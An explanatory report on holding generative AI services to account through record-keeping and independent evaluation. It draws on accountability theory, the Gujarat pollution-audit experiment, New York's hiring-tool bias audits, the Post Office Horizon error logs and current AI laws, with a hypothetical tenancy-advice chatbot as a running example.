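# Independent evaluation and documentation in holding generative AI services to account

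## What accountability requires from a generative AI service

A generative AI service uses a generative model to produce text, images, code or actions on request. Developers train these models on very large amounts of data, and the public knows them mainly through chatbots such as ChatGPT. Many organisations that offer a service buy access to a model instead of training one. They write instructions for it, connect it to their own documents and offer the result to customers, patients or tenants. The developer is the organisation that trains the model, and the provider is the one that offers the service to users, though one company can be both.

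A person harmed by a generative AI service usually sees only its answer. The instructions behind that answer, the model version, the tests run before launch and the decision to accept the remaining faults are all internal to the organisations concerned. Keeping records throughout the life of the service and commissioning independent evaluation can make this information visible to outsiders. Independent evaluation means testing or review by a party that has no stake in the result and controls its own methods and conclusions.

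A hypothetical housing charity runs a tenancy-advice chatbot. It buys access to a model that a large developer hosts on its own computers. The charity has written the chatbot's instructions, given it a library of guidance pages to search, and added a filter that passes urgent cases to a human adviser. The chatbot holds 40,000 conversations a month. In one of them, a tenant asks how long she has to challenge an eviction notice. The chatbot gives her a date two weeks too late, and she loses her chance to challenge the notice.

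### A relation with five parts

Writers on AI often borrow their idea of accountability from the study of government. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens wanted to find out whether European Union institutions were accountable, and complained that the word had become a "dustbin filled with good intentions". He therefore defined accountability narrowly, as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a regulator, a parliament, an audit office or a single journalist.

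Anyone examining a service can ask five questions: who answers, to whom, for what, by what standard and with what consequences. Four of these come from Bovens's definition. The question about standards comes from a later framework by Bovens, Goodin and Schillemans (2014), in *The Oxford Handbook of Public Accountability*.

It is often unclear who should answer for a decision, because many people contribute to it before it takes effect. Bovens described four ways a forum can assign responsibility. It can hold the organisation liable, start with the person at the top, treat every member as answerable for the whole, or judge each person by what they did. Bovens thought individual judgement the most morally defensible, but it also requires the most evidence. For the wrong eviction date, a court could hold just the charity liable. To judge individuals, it would have to know who chose the model,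 who wrote the instruction about deadlines and who approved the launch.

The charity also faces several forums, among them the tenant, its trustees, its funders and the data protection authority. Each forum wants different information and applies its own criteria, which Bovens called the problem of many eyes. A funder may ask how many tenants the chatbot helped last year, while a court will want to know about a single conversation.

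The charity must justify its decision to let the chatbot answer questions about deadlines, the checking that preceded that decision, and the handling of the complaint afterwards. These make up its conduct, whereas the chatbot's sentence about the deadline is an output. The standard for judging the conduct might come from housing law, the professional practice of advisers, or the charity's own promise that its guidance is up to date.

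Bovens argued that an organisation that faces no possible consequences is only giving out information. He preferred the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because an ombudsman often has no power to punish but can still win redress, and because a forum may also reward. For the charity, consequences could include damages, the loss of a grant or bad coverage in the local press.

The actor must feel obliged to give its account, but the obligation need not be legal. Laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation require some record-keeping, while Bovens counted voluntary audits as a self-imposed obligation. Bovens and colleagues describe a middle case in which an organisation has little real choice but to tighten its own rules to forestall regulation.

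Publication alone does not make a company accountable. A company can post a system card (a public summary of a service's uses, tests and limits) and never be questioned about it. In *LAAF*, a review of 122 studies bearing on accountability in language-model applications, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) call this kind of transparency "publication without consequence".

### Trust and trustworthiness

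Organisations often say they also invite scrutiny because they want the public to trust them. In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, a lecture of March 2009, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that this is the wrong aim. An organisation cannot produce trust directly, because other people decide whether to give it. Trust is valuable to those people only when they have placed it well, and the clients of the financier Bernard Madoff, who entrusted billions to a fraud, would have done better to trust him less. Trustworthiness is a quality of the organisation itself. On this argument, an audit is justified only if it supports trustworthiness and shows outsiders where it is present or missing.

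An outsider should look for honesty, competence and reliability, which O'Neill and Bardrick (2017) name in *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency*. For the chatbot, honesty would mean telling tenants that it can get dates wrong, and competence would mean that it rarely does. Reliability is the hardest to establish from outside, because the charity has to remain honest and competent next month, perhaps with a different version of the model.

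According to O'Neill, systems of accountability are meant to create incentives to behave well and to give non-experts some evidence for deciding whom to trust. A system can do the first and fail at the second. Her example was the medical consent form, which protects the hospital but is hard for many patients to understand. A long technical report on the tenancy chatbot could have the same defect, because a tenant might learn nothing from it even if a regulator's engineer learned a great deal.

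O'Neill also noted that polls generally showed trust falling over the twenty or thirty years in which institutions had strengthened accountability. This does not prove that stronger accountability caused the decline, and she accepted that real malpractice explains part of it. But it is a reason not to assume that another layer of checking will reassure people, and she thought that some schemes also fail to improve conduct.

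### What records supply and what evaluation supplies

Holding someone to account takes facts, a standard to judge them by and some power to act on the judgement. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes a passage in which the political scientist Johan Olsen lists roughly these requirements. Records and evaluation contribute at different points.

Records show what the organisation did and what it knew. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between records *from* a system and records *about* it. The first kind includes logs, which are time-stamped records made automatically while the service runs. The second covers documents about the system's purpose, data, tests and decisions. In the eviction case, the log would show the tenant's question, the guidance page that the search returned and the date that the chatbot gave. The documents would show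 whether anyone at the charity had tested deadlines before launch, and whether the charity launched the chatbot knowing that it got some of them wrong. Software cannot record the reasons for such a decision, so a person has to write them down at the time.

Independent evaluation checks whether the claims in those records are true. Suppose the charity's file states that the chatbot gave the right deadline for 98 of 100 test questions. An evaluator can repeat the test, assess whether the questions resemble the ones tenants actually type, and compare the score with the chatbot's accuracy in a sample of logged conversations.

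An evaluator without records can still ask the chatbot 500 questions and find 30 wrong dates, but cannot trace the errors to their source. The fault might lie in the model, an out-of-date guidance page or an instruction to keep answers short. The test results alone also will not show whether the charity already knew about the problem.

Records that nobody checks are weak evidence, because they are claims by the party with most to lose. Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 professionals who build, manage or use algorithmic systems. While 87% worked for organisations that automatically recorded information about their systems, only 11% reported queries or challenges about the records from outside. Sixteen per cent had found problems in the records, such as missing details. Almost a quarter said that employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping, and one described people making mass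 changes to data to fit their performance targets, then reversing them after the audit. The respondents came from an online panel and were describing their own workplaces, with algorithmic systems of every sort, so the percentages are a poor guide to generative AI. The account of the reversed changes is still relevant to planning an audit, because an evaluator who saw only the current state of a file would have missed them.

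The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) explicitly linked independent evaluation and documentation in its March 2024 report on AI accountability. The chapter *AI System Documentation* (2024) described record-keeping as part of evaluation as the basis for "end to end" accountability. Another chapter, *Independent Evaluations* (2024), listed questions for auditors about a system's fitness for purpose, risks, data and controls. The list also included whether there was enough documentation across the system's lifecycle for an evaluator to answer the other questions, which makes missing documentation an audit finding in itself.

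Evaluators have to rely on others to impose consequences. Bovens observed that audit offices can expose waste and suggest improvements but usually cannot enforce them. Parliament has to press the minister, who presses the agency. An evaluator who finds the chatbot's deadlines unreliable similarly depends on trustees who can suspend the chatbot, a funder who can withdraw money or a court that can award damages.

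### Why generative services are hard to hold to account

Auditors of public spending inspect accounts that stay the same during the inspection, but a generative service may not give the same answer twice. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Chen, Zaharia and Zou on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two earlier OpenAI models, in which the same version gave a different answer when asked again in 2.8% and 7.0% of cases. If the lower rate held for the tenancy chatbot, and each conversation contained one question, about 1,100 tenants a month would have received a different answer had they asked again. The rate could be quite different for another model and other questions, but a single correct reply in a test would still be weak evidence of what the next tenant will read.

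The model behind a service can also change. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) explains that companies hosting models alter the weights (the numbers set by training), the safety policies and the supporting infrastructure, while the address that a customer's software uses to reach the model stays the same. It reports that the share of GPT-4's code that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a more recent case, in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart and under the same model name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. *Silent Updates* (2026) concludes that the model in the compliance documents may not be the one that users are getting. Service providers also make their own changes. If the charity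 rewrites a guidance page, for example, a test run before the change no longer describes the chatbot.

Tenants will also use the chatbot in many ways, such as asking about mould, writing in Polish, requesting a draft letter to a landlord or telling it about a divorce. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Study on the Framework for Evaluating the Ethics and Trustworthiness of Generative AI* that measures such as accuracy suit tasks with correct answers, whereas the quality of generated content often depends on context and the assessor's judgement. Chaturvedi and colleagues note that a database with no matching record returns nothing, but a language model returns something even when it lacks the knowledge the question requires, and it may word a mistake exactly as it words a fact.

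Finally, several organisations share the work, and none of them sees all of it. Researchers use the term "accountability horizon", which *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) takes up, for the limit on what an organisation can see beyond its own contractual partners. *Position is Power* (2025) describes how each organisation in the chain can add hidden instructions to a model but can see only its own. If the service starts to treat some group of people worse, the provider cannot tell whether its own instructions, another organisation's, or the combination caused this. Limited visibility also weakens explanations. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) describes a downstream developer that must explain its system's predictions but cannot probe the models it bought, so it has to build its explanation from other companies' explanations.

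### Dividing responsibility across the lifecycle

A service's lifecycle runs from purpose and design through data, training, testing, release, operation and change to withdrawal. Control shifts between organisations during these stages, as the charity's chatbot illustrates.

| Stage | Who controls it | What an outsider would need to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and design | Charity | What the chatbot is for and which questions go to a human adviser |
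| Data | Developer (training data); charity (guidance pages) | Where the data came from and when someone last checked the pages |
| Training | Developer | How the developer shaped the model's behaviour and what limits it knew of |
| Testing | Both, separately | What each tested, on which version, with what result |
| Release | Developer (model); charity (chatbot) | Who gave approval and what they knew at the time |
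| Operation | Charity, on the developer's computers | What happened in a particular conversation |
| Change | Either, at any time | What changed, when, and who told whom |
| Withdrawal | Either | Why the service stopped and which records survive |

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes dividing responsibility according to what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. By that measure, the charity is responsible for an out-of-date guidance page, and the developer is responsible for an unannounced update that made the model more likely to get dates wrong, though the charity would still have to explain why it had no way of noticing. Holding the charity alone responsible for every row would be simpler, but it would leave the developer with no reason to pass on what it knows.

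The tenant chose the words of her question and relied on the answer, but Chaturvedi and colleagues class affected people like her as a forum to which the others are accountable. A human adviser who repeats the chatbot's date to a client is accountable for it. Chaturvedi and colleagues warn that people faced with a confident output may defer to it rather than decide for themselves.

*Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025) recommends drawing up a table before deployment that names who is responsible for each task. The tasks include model design, data stewardship, approval, incident response, redress for users and notifying regulators. A small charity may have only four people to cover them all, so the same name will appear against several tasks, but an outsider can still see where someone is checking their own work.

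### Kinds of evaluation and kinds of evaluator

People use "evaluation", "verification" and "audit" loosely, so a provider that buys one may believe it has bought another. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines evaluation as any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation operating it. Counting how often the chatbot gets a deadline right is an evaluation, but the charity needs a criterion to judge whether the result is good enough. Verification establishes whether a claim, such as the charity's 98 out of 100, is true. An audit is a structured examination that checks an organisation's claims and practices against stated criteria, and it may draw on both evaluation and verification. If the criterion is that a qualified adviser reviews every guidance page each quarter, an auditor might look for evidence in the charity's files as well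 as in the chatbot's answers.

Internal evaluation, by the organisation that built or runs the service, has the advantage of access. In 2024 NTIA judged it more mature than external evaluation and expected it to be the usual starting point, but thought it unlikely to be enough, since organisations may judge themselves more leniently than outsiders would. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) reports that Rumman Chowdhury, who led the non-profit Humane Intelligence, raised the same objection at a workshop that year, describing companies that write their own tests and "grade themselves".

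A commissioned evaluator is an outside firm or expert hired by the developer or provider. The work's independence depends on who controls the methods and conclusions, and on what the evaluator could lose by reporting an unwelcome result. Some campaigners reject the arrangement altogether. In a framework quoted in NTIA's *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024), Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC group audits by contracted vendors with internal audits and argue that in practice both tend to strengthen the largest companies.

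Government bodies also evaluate AI systems, either under legal powers or by agreement with developers. At the same workshop, Lama Ahmad of OpenAI said the company's outside assessments include partnering with national AI safety institutes, recruiting external testers to attack its systems, and supporting independent research.

Uninvited evaluators, such as academics, journalists and campaign groups, need no permission where a service is open to the public, but they have the least protection. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, told the workshop that it is unclear whom to notify about a flaw in a hosted model, because the flaw affects the developer and every provider that has built on the model. A law student testing the tenancy chatbot might find that it gets eviction deadlines wrong, but have no way to find out whether the charity or the developer should fix it, or whether either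 of them knew.

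## Whether independent checks and good records change behaviour

The case for outside scrutiny rests partly on the prediction that organisations will report more honestly and behave better when someone independent checks them. There is little direct evidence about generative AI products. The most rigorous test of the prediction comes from factories in India, and the closest test in AI comes from hiring software in New York. The British Post Office scandal shows the uses and limits of an internal error log.

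### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution and sent a report to the state regulator. As safeguards, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose the right to practise. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, which was less than the measurements cost at most plants, so some auditors were presumably not taking them all.

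*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which the researchers worked with the regulator to change these terms for about half of the 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, chosen at random. The other plants kept the existing terms. For the 233 plants in the treatment group, the researchers picked the auditor at random, and a common pool paid 45,000 rupees per audit regardless of the results. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

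Towards the end of the second year, the colleges re-measured pollution at some of the unreformed plants too. Auditors there had reported 7% of plants as over the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges' readings put 59% over it. Across all pollutants, auditors had wrongly reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The reforms cut these false reports by about 80%. Several audit firms worked for both groups of plants at once, and the same firm reported more honestly under the new terms, so the improvement did not come from better firms joining the scheme.

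The effect on pollution was smaller. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the treatment group than at those in the comparison group (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Part of that gap came from a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers capped the most extreme readings. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

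Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off power in more than 70% of cases where a plant's pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was above the limit by a factor of less than one and a half. Plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report, and they seem not to have changed much.

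The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most. The sample was too small to test each change separately, and the researchers doubted that some would work alone. For instance, a plant that can still choose its auditor can look for a lenient one even if somebody else pays the auditor.

| Part of the package | What it was meant to prevent | Evidence of its separate effect |
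|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Plants shopping for a lenient auditor | None |
| Flat fee from a common pool | Pay that depends on a favourable report | None |
| Re-checking of readings | Invented or careless measurements | Tentative: at unreformed plants, firms reported more accurately after a recent re-check |
| Pay for accuracy (second year) | Doing the minimum for a fixed fee | Suggestive: reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when it began |

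The experiment also did not test how much access an evaluator needs or what happens when the evaluator rather than the client chooses the tests, both of which matter for AI. Auditors in both groups could reach the same chimneys and outlets, and the regulations fixed what they measured and how they reported it.

Re-checking would also work fairly well for the housing charity's chatbot, as long as the chatbot's version stayed the same. A second evaluator could repeat a fifth of the questions about eviction deadlines and compare the results. But when advice has no single correct answer, paying the first evaluator for "accuracy" would mean paying for agreement with the second.

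The reforms did not solve the problem of plants failing to file audits. Roughly three in ten filed none in a given year, and the share was similar in both groups. These plants usually claimed that the scheme did not cover them.

### New York's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 has the same weakness on a much larger scale. Since July 2023 it has required employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" in hiring or promotion to commission a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor, post a summary online and notify candidates. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. It was the first law anywhere to require independent audits of commercial algorithms, though the tools mostly score, rank or filter applicants, and few of the audits concern anything like a chatbot.

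The audit's main calculation is the impact ratio. If a tool advances 50 of 100 male applicants and 40 of 100 female applicants, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the impact ratio for women is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 requires the employer to publish the ratio but sets no minimum, so an employer can comply while reporting a low ratio.

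Five months after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for work (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. They found no audit report for about 95% of the employers, but the researchers could not tell how many of those employers were breaking the law, because the law leaves each employer to decide whether it applies.

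The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers can buy the same software and have different duties, depending on how they describe their hiring process. An employer that wants to avoid an audit can say its recruiters treat the score as one factor among several. Outsiders cannot check this, and the law provides no formal way to challenge it.

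A missing audit could therefore mean that the employer has no such tool, has not heard of the law, has decided that the law does not cover its tool, or has commissioned an audit and kept the result private. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because the public cannot tell compliance from violation. They also point out that an employer has good reason not to publish. The fine could in theory reach $547,500 a year, but a published audit showing a low ratio might bring a discrimination claim that costs far more. Nearly all the audits they found reported ratios above 0.8, which may mean that employers with worse figures did not publish.

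The audits that employers did publish are often hard to interpret. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected 116 of them, from 44 reports, over the law's first sixteen months. Some auditors had used invented applicants instead of real ones, and in at least one case had generated the scores with a random-number function, so the result had no bearing on how the tool treats anyone. In 83% of the audits, the auditors did not know the race or sex of some applicants.

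Missing data can hide a low impact ratio. Suppose the tool in the example above had also assessed 20 applicants whose sex nobody recorded. If all 20 were women, the impact ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.67 if the tool had rejected them all (a selection rate of 40 out of 120) and rise to 1 if it had advanced them all (60 out of 120). Gerchick and colleagues calculated such ranges for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could lie below 0.8 in the worst case, which they thought unlikely. On the milder assumption that the missing applicants resembled the rest, the figure was 28%.

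The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection was supposed to enforce the law, mainly by answering complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that judged the department's first two years of enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff examined the same set and found at least 17 potential violations. The staff also called the city's hotline to complain about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

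All 32 companies had already published an audit, so even a perfect review of them would have missed every employer that had wrongly decided the law did not apply. Wright and colleagues read the law as giving the department no power to investigate without a complaint, but the Comptroller concluded that it could act on its own initiative and rarely did.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to research why so few people complained, to set up a process for finding violations proactively, or to fully investigate the possible violations the Comptroller identified. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement, but their account of the refusals is specific.

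Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a department with a new commissioner, more staff and a research division, and advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. More investigators could check employers' claims about how they use a score, but employers who describe their process accurately would still have the discretion that the definition gives them.

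Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that the law had led some employers to avoid the tools altogether, even without enforcement. Whether applicants gained depends on what replaced the tools, since the law requires no audit of human recruiters. In a similar duty for generative AI, the definition of a covered service deserves as much care as the audit. If the duty applied only to chatbots that "substantially replace" an adviser, the housing charity could exempt itself by adding a line telling tenants to confirm every answer with a person.

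### The Horizon error logs

Horizon was the accounting system that Fujitsu built and ran for the British Post Office, which began installing it in branches in 1999. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office generally held the subpostmaster, the self-employed person running the branch, responsible for the money. It prosecuted hundreds of them for offences such as theft and false accounting. Henderson Chambers' *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation* (2020) recounts that the Post Office answered complaints about the system for many years by asserting that it was "robust".

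Fujitsu's support engineers recorded Horizon's faults in a Known Error Log, which described problems and workarounds, and tracked individual incidents in a ticketing system called PEAK. Subpostmasters could see neither. A subpostmaster accused of stealing knew only that the figures on the screen did not match the cash in the branch, and could not find out whether engineers had seen the same problem elsewhere.

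One PEAK ticket, from August 2011, concerned ARQ returns, the extracts of transaction data that Fujitsu supplied and the Post Office used in its prosecutions. *The Post Office Group Litigation, Advice on the Common Issues Judgment* (2019), which dealt with the litigation's implications for past convictions, lists the ticket among its materials under the heading of a missing "reversal indicator" in those returns. A reversal cancels an earlier transaction, so anyone reading an extract without the indicator could misunderstand what had happened in the branch.

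A group of 555 subpostmasters obtained the logs through a civil case against the Post Office, which at first resisted disclosing the Known Error Log. Once the claimants had that log and the PEAK tickets, the experts could trace faults through the engineers' own entries instead of arguing about whether such faults were possible.

The High Court of Justice's *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (2019) went heavily against the Post Office. An appendix, the *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019), lists the faults and the years they occurred. The first is a "receipts and payments mismatch", in which a discrepancy could disappear from the branch's screen but remain in the central accounts. *Note on Potential Appeal of Horizon Judgment* (2019) told the Post Office that it had "lost on virtually every point", apart from a finding that the current version of Horizon was "relatively robust". In April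 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions and criticised the Post Office for failing to investigate and disclose problems with Horizon.

Good records did not change the Post Office's behaviour while they were kept internal. The engineers were logging faults while the prosecutions were going ahead. The logs began to matter when people with an opposing interest could read them and a judge could act on what those people found. One case cannot show how often disclosure has this effect. The logs were also not the only evidence, because a former Fujitsu engineer testified that staff could alter branch accounts remotely. But without records written at the time, it would have been much harder to establish what had gone wrong in a particular year.

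The housing charity and its developer divide the work much as the Post Office and Fujitsu did, and the developer might keep a list of known faults in its model that the charity has never seen. But a wrong eviction date from a chatbot is less likely to leave a trace than a fault in accounting software. Horizon's errors could surface when sums failed to balance, and an engineer could often find the line of code responsible. A misstated deadline causes no such discrepancy, so the mistake may not be logged unless a tenant discovers it and complains.

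### Ritual and audit washing

The accounting scholar Michael Power gave the best-known sceptical account of auditing in *The Audit Society* (1997). Britain had by then extended audits from company accounts to hospitals, universities and local government. Power argued that many of these audits had become "rituals of verification" that reassured people more than they informed them. Auditors can seldom inspect the work itself at a reasonable cost, so they inspect the organisation's system for controlling it. The organisation learns to produce the paperwork these inspections require.

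Power described two ways in which auditing goes wrong. In the first, which he called decoupling, a few staff satisfy the auditors while everybody else works as before. The charity's file could contain a signature for every quarterly review of its guidance pages, although the adviser who signed spent ten seconds on each. In the second, colonisation, people concentrate on what the auditor counts, and their work gets worse as a result. The charity might perfect the chatbot's answers to 100 test questions about deadlines and neglect the advice it gives about mould. Power also observed that when an audit fails, people usually demand more auditing, so repeated failure does little to discredit the practice.

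An audit can be a ritual in this sense without anyone acting in bad faith. "Audit washing" is a more pointed charge, that an organisation uses an audit to look accountable while avoiding real scrutiny. Gerchick and colleagues list it among the concerns about hiring audits, and some of the documents they collected show how it could work. One audit based entirely on test data displayed every result in green. A software vendor announced that its audit had ensured its screening features were free of bias, although the public version of the audit appeared to omit the number of applicants in each group. One auditor gave "pass" marks to tools for which it lacked demographic data on most applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had given a failing mark. The researchers do not establish that any of these companies meant to mislead, but the audits would have reassured job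 applicants without good reason.

Campaigners have raised a similar worry about newer proposals for AI. In September 2026 the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warned that a badly designed system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people". It cited Local Law 144 as a law apparently too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

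The Gujarat experiment is the most persuasive answer to Power's critique. Before it, audits there were close to pure ritual. Auditors filed reports on pollution they had apparently not always measured, and the regulator, knowing this, gave the reports only a cursory review. Within two years, the same audit firms produced much better information, once the plants no longer chose or paid them and someone else repeated their measurements. This suggests the audits had been empty because of the terms on which auditors worked, which a regulator can change.

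Power's supporters could answer that somebody must now check the re-checkers. Duflo and colleagues accept that the colleges might begin colluding with auditors if the scheme ran for longer. Adding layers helps less if each one only reads the paperwork of the layer below. In Gujarat the colleges went back to the chimney and the outlet pipe, and an equivalent check on the charity would put new questions to the chatbot as well as inspecting the evaluator's spreadsheet. Even then, someone must be willing to act on the finding. The New York Comptroller's review, a second layer of checking, found cases the city had missed, but the city declined to investigate them fully.

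*Frontier AI Auditing*, which argues for much deeper audits of the leading developers, acknowledges that they could become a "checkbox exercise". Its safeguards include letting auditors set their own measures instead of validating the company's, examining the organisation as a whole, and having findings expire when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. Expiry would address one common form of empty assurance, a certificate for a version that users no longer have. The paper also proposes a non-profit body to oversee the auditors, with the power to withdraw their accreditation. Power would have predicted an additional layer of this kind, and whether his criticism applies to it will depend on whether the body tests systems or only reviews files. None of these safeguards yet has evidence comparable to that from the Gujarat experiment.

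### Evidence from generative AI products

There is little evidence that outside evaluation has led to lasting changes in generative AI products, partly because of how evaluations are done. The Gujarat results cannot be used to estimate the effect of independent evaluation on a chatbot. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, most outside assessments rely on public information and public versions of products. When developers grant more access, they usually do so under private contracts, and they can influence the timing, the scope and what the evaluator publishes. If a developer fixes a fault after an evaluation, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the evaluator prompted the fix or the developer had already planned it, and it is even harder to count the findings that developers ignored.

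A convincing study would need to compare similar services with and without the evaluation, have someone other than the evaluator take the measurements, and follow up some months later, as Duflo and colleagues did. Individual providers can run a more modest test. For example, the charity could have an adviser check a sample of logged answers every month, on eviction deadlines and on an unrelated topic such as mould, and then commission an evaluation that covers only deadlines. If errors fell only on deadlines after the charity had acted on the evaluator's report, the evaluation would be a likelier cause than a general improvement in the developer's model, which would probably reduce errors on both topics.

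## Which laws and standards require records or outside evaluation

The EU, China, South Korea and several US states have already passed rules that require AI companies to keep or publish records. From 2028, Illinois will also require the largest developers to hire an outside auditor every year. Most of these duties fall on the company that trained the model. An organisation that builds a chatbot on somebody else's model, such as the housing charity, has far fewer duties.

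Which rules apply to a provider depends mostly on where its users are, whether it trained the model itself, and what people use the service to decide. The table lists the main laws and standards as of early December 2026. In the US rows, which use terms from the state laws, a "frontier developer" trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a "large frontier developer" also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

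| Instrument | Who must comply | Records | Outside evaluation | Start | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | Developers offering such models in the EU | Yes | No | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act: models with systemic risk | Developers of the most capable models, presumed to be those above 10²⁵ operations | Yes | Only through a voluntary code | As above | As above |
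| EU AI Act: high-risk systems | Organisations that build or use AI for listed purposes | Yes | For a minority of systems | 2 December 2027; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | Generally as above |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | Yes | No | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | Yes | No | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million |
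| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | Yes | Yearly compliance audit of large developers | 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Massachusetts Senate provision (not yet law) | Mainly large frontier developers | Yes | Yearly compliance audit, plus model evaluation at least every 120 days | 1 January 2027 at the earliest | $1 million, then $3 million |
| China, GB/T 45654-2025 | Providers of generative AI services to the public (recommended, not compulsory) | Yes | No, but it fixes the provider's own tests | 1 November 2025 | None in the standard itself |
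| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Businesses that develop or offer AI | For high-impact AI and the largest models | No, though the law encourages it | 22 January 2026 | 30 million won |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Volunteers | Yes | Audit by a certification body, for those who want a certificate | Published December 2023 | Loss of the certificate |

### Working out the charity's duties

The charity did not train its model, so the duties attached to general-purpose and frontier models belong to the developer, even though the charity wrote instructions and added a library of guidance pages. Retraining the model usually would not change that either. Under guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025, a company that modifies a model counts as its developer only if the modification took more than about a third of the computing power of the original training.

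If the charity's tenants live in the EU, it has had to make clear to them since August 2026 that they are talking to an AI system. Further duties depend on how the chatbot is used. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring, credit scoring and deciding on a public authority's behalf who receives essential benefits, but not general advice to tenants. If a council asked the charity in 2028 to have the chatbot rank applicants for emergency housing, the chatbot would probably become a high-risk system, and the charity would need a technical file, automatic logs and a process for managing risk. The charity would do well to write a short note now on why the present chatbot falls outside the list, and to reread it whenever someone proposes a new feature.

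The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois would give the charity no duties. The Massachusetts bill that contains the frontier provision would also require any "commercial entity" using a chatbot to disclose that it is doing so. The legislature has not yet enacted this requirement, and "commercial entity" may not cover a charity. South Korea would expect the charity to tell users in advance that the service runs on generative AI. China recommends, but does not require, the tests described below for anyone offering such a service to the public.

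None of these laws or standards would have required the charity to hire an outside evaluator, and none sets a minimum accuracy for advice about eviction deadlines. The tenant who lost her chance to challenge the notice would have to rely on older law, such as negligence, or on conditions a funder had written into a grant. The charity does get some help from the EU Act, which requires developers to tell companies that build on their models what those models can and cannot do. The charity can therefore ask in writing for the known weaknesses of the version it uses and keep the reply.

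### The EU AI Act

The Act uses "provider" for the company that develops a model or system and puts it on the market under its own name. This report calls the provider of a model the developer. The charity would be the provider of its chatbot in both senses.

Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document their models, inform downstream companies, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers whose models were already on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply. The Act exempts most open-source models from the documentation duties, unless they carry systemic risk, meaning their capabilities could cause serious harm across the EU.

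A developer whose model carries systemic risk must also test it, including by attacking it as an adversary would, and must reduce the risks, secure the model and report serious incidents. The Act lets the developer do this testing itself. Its threshold of 10²⁵ operations is a tenth of the one in the US state laws, so the EU rules cover more models.

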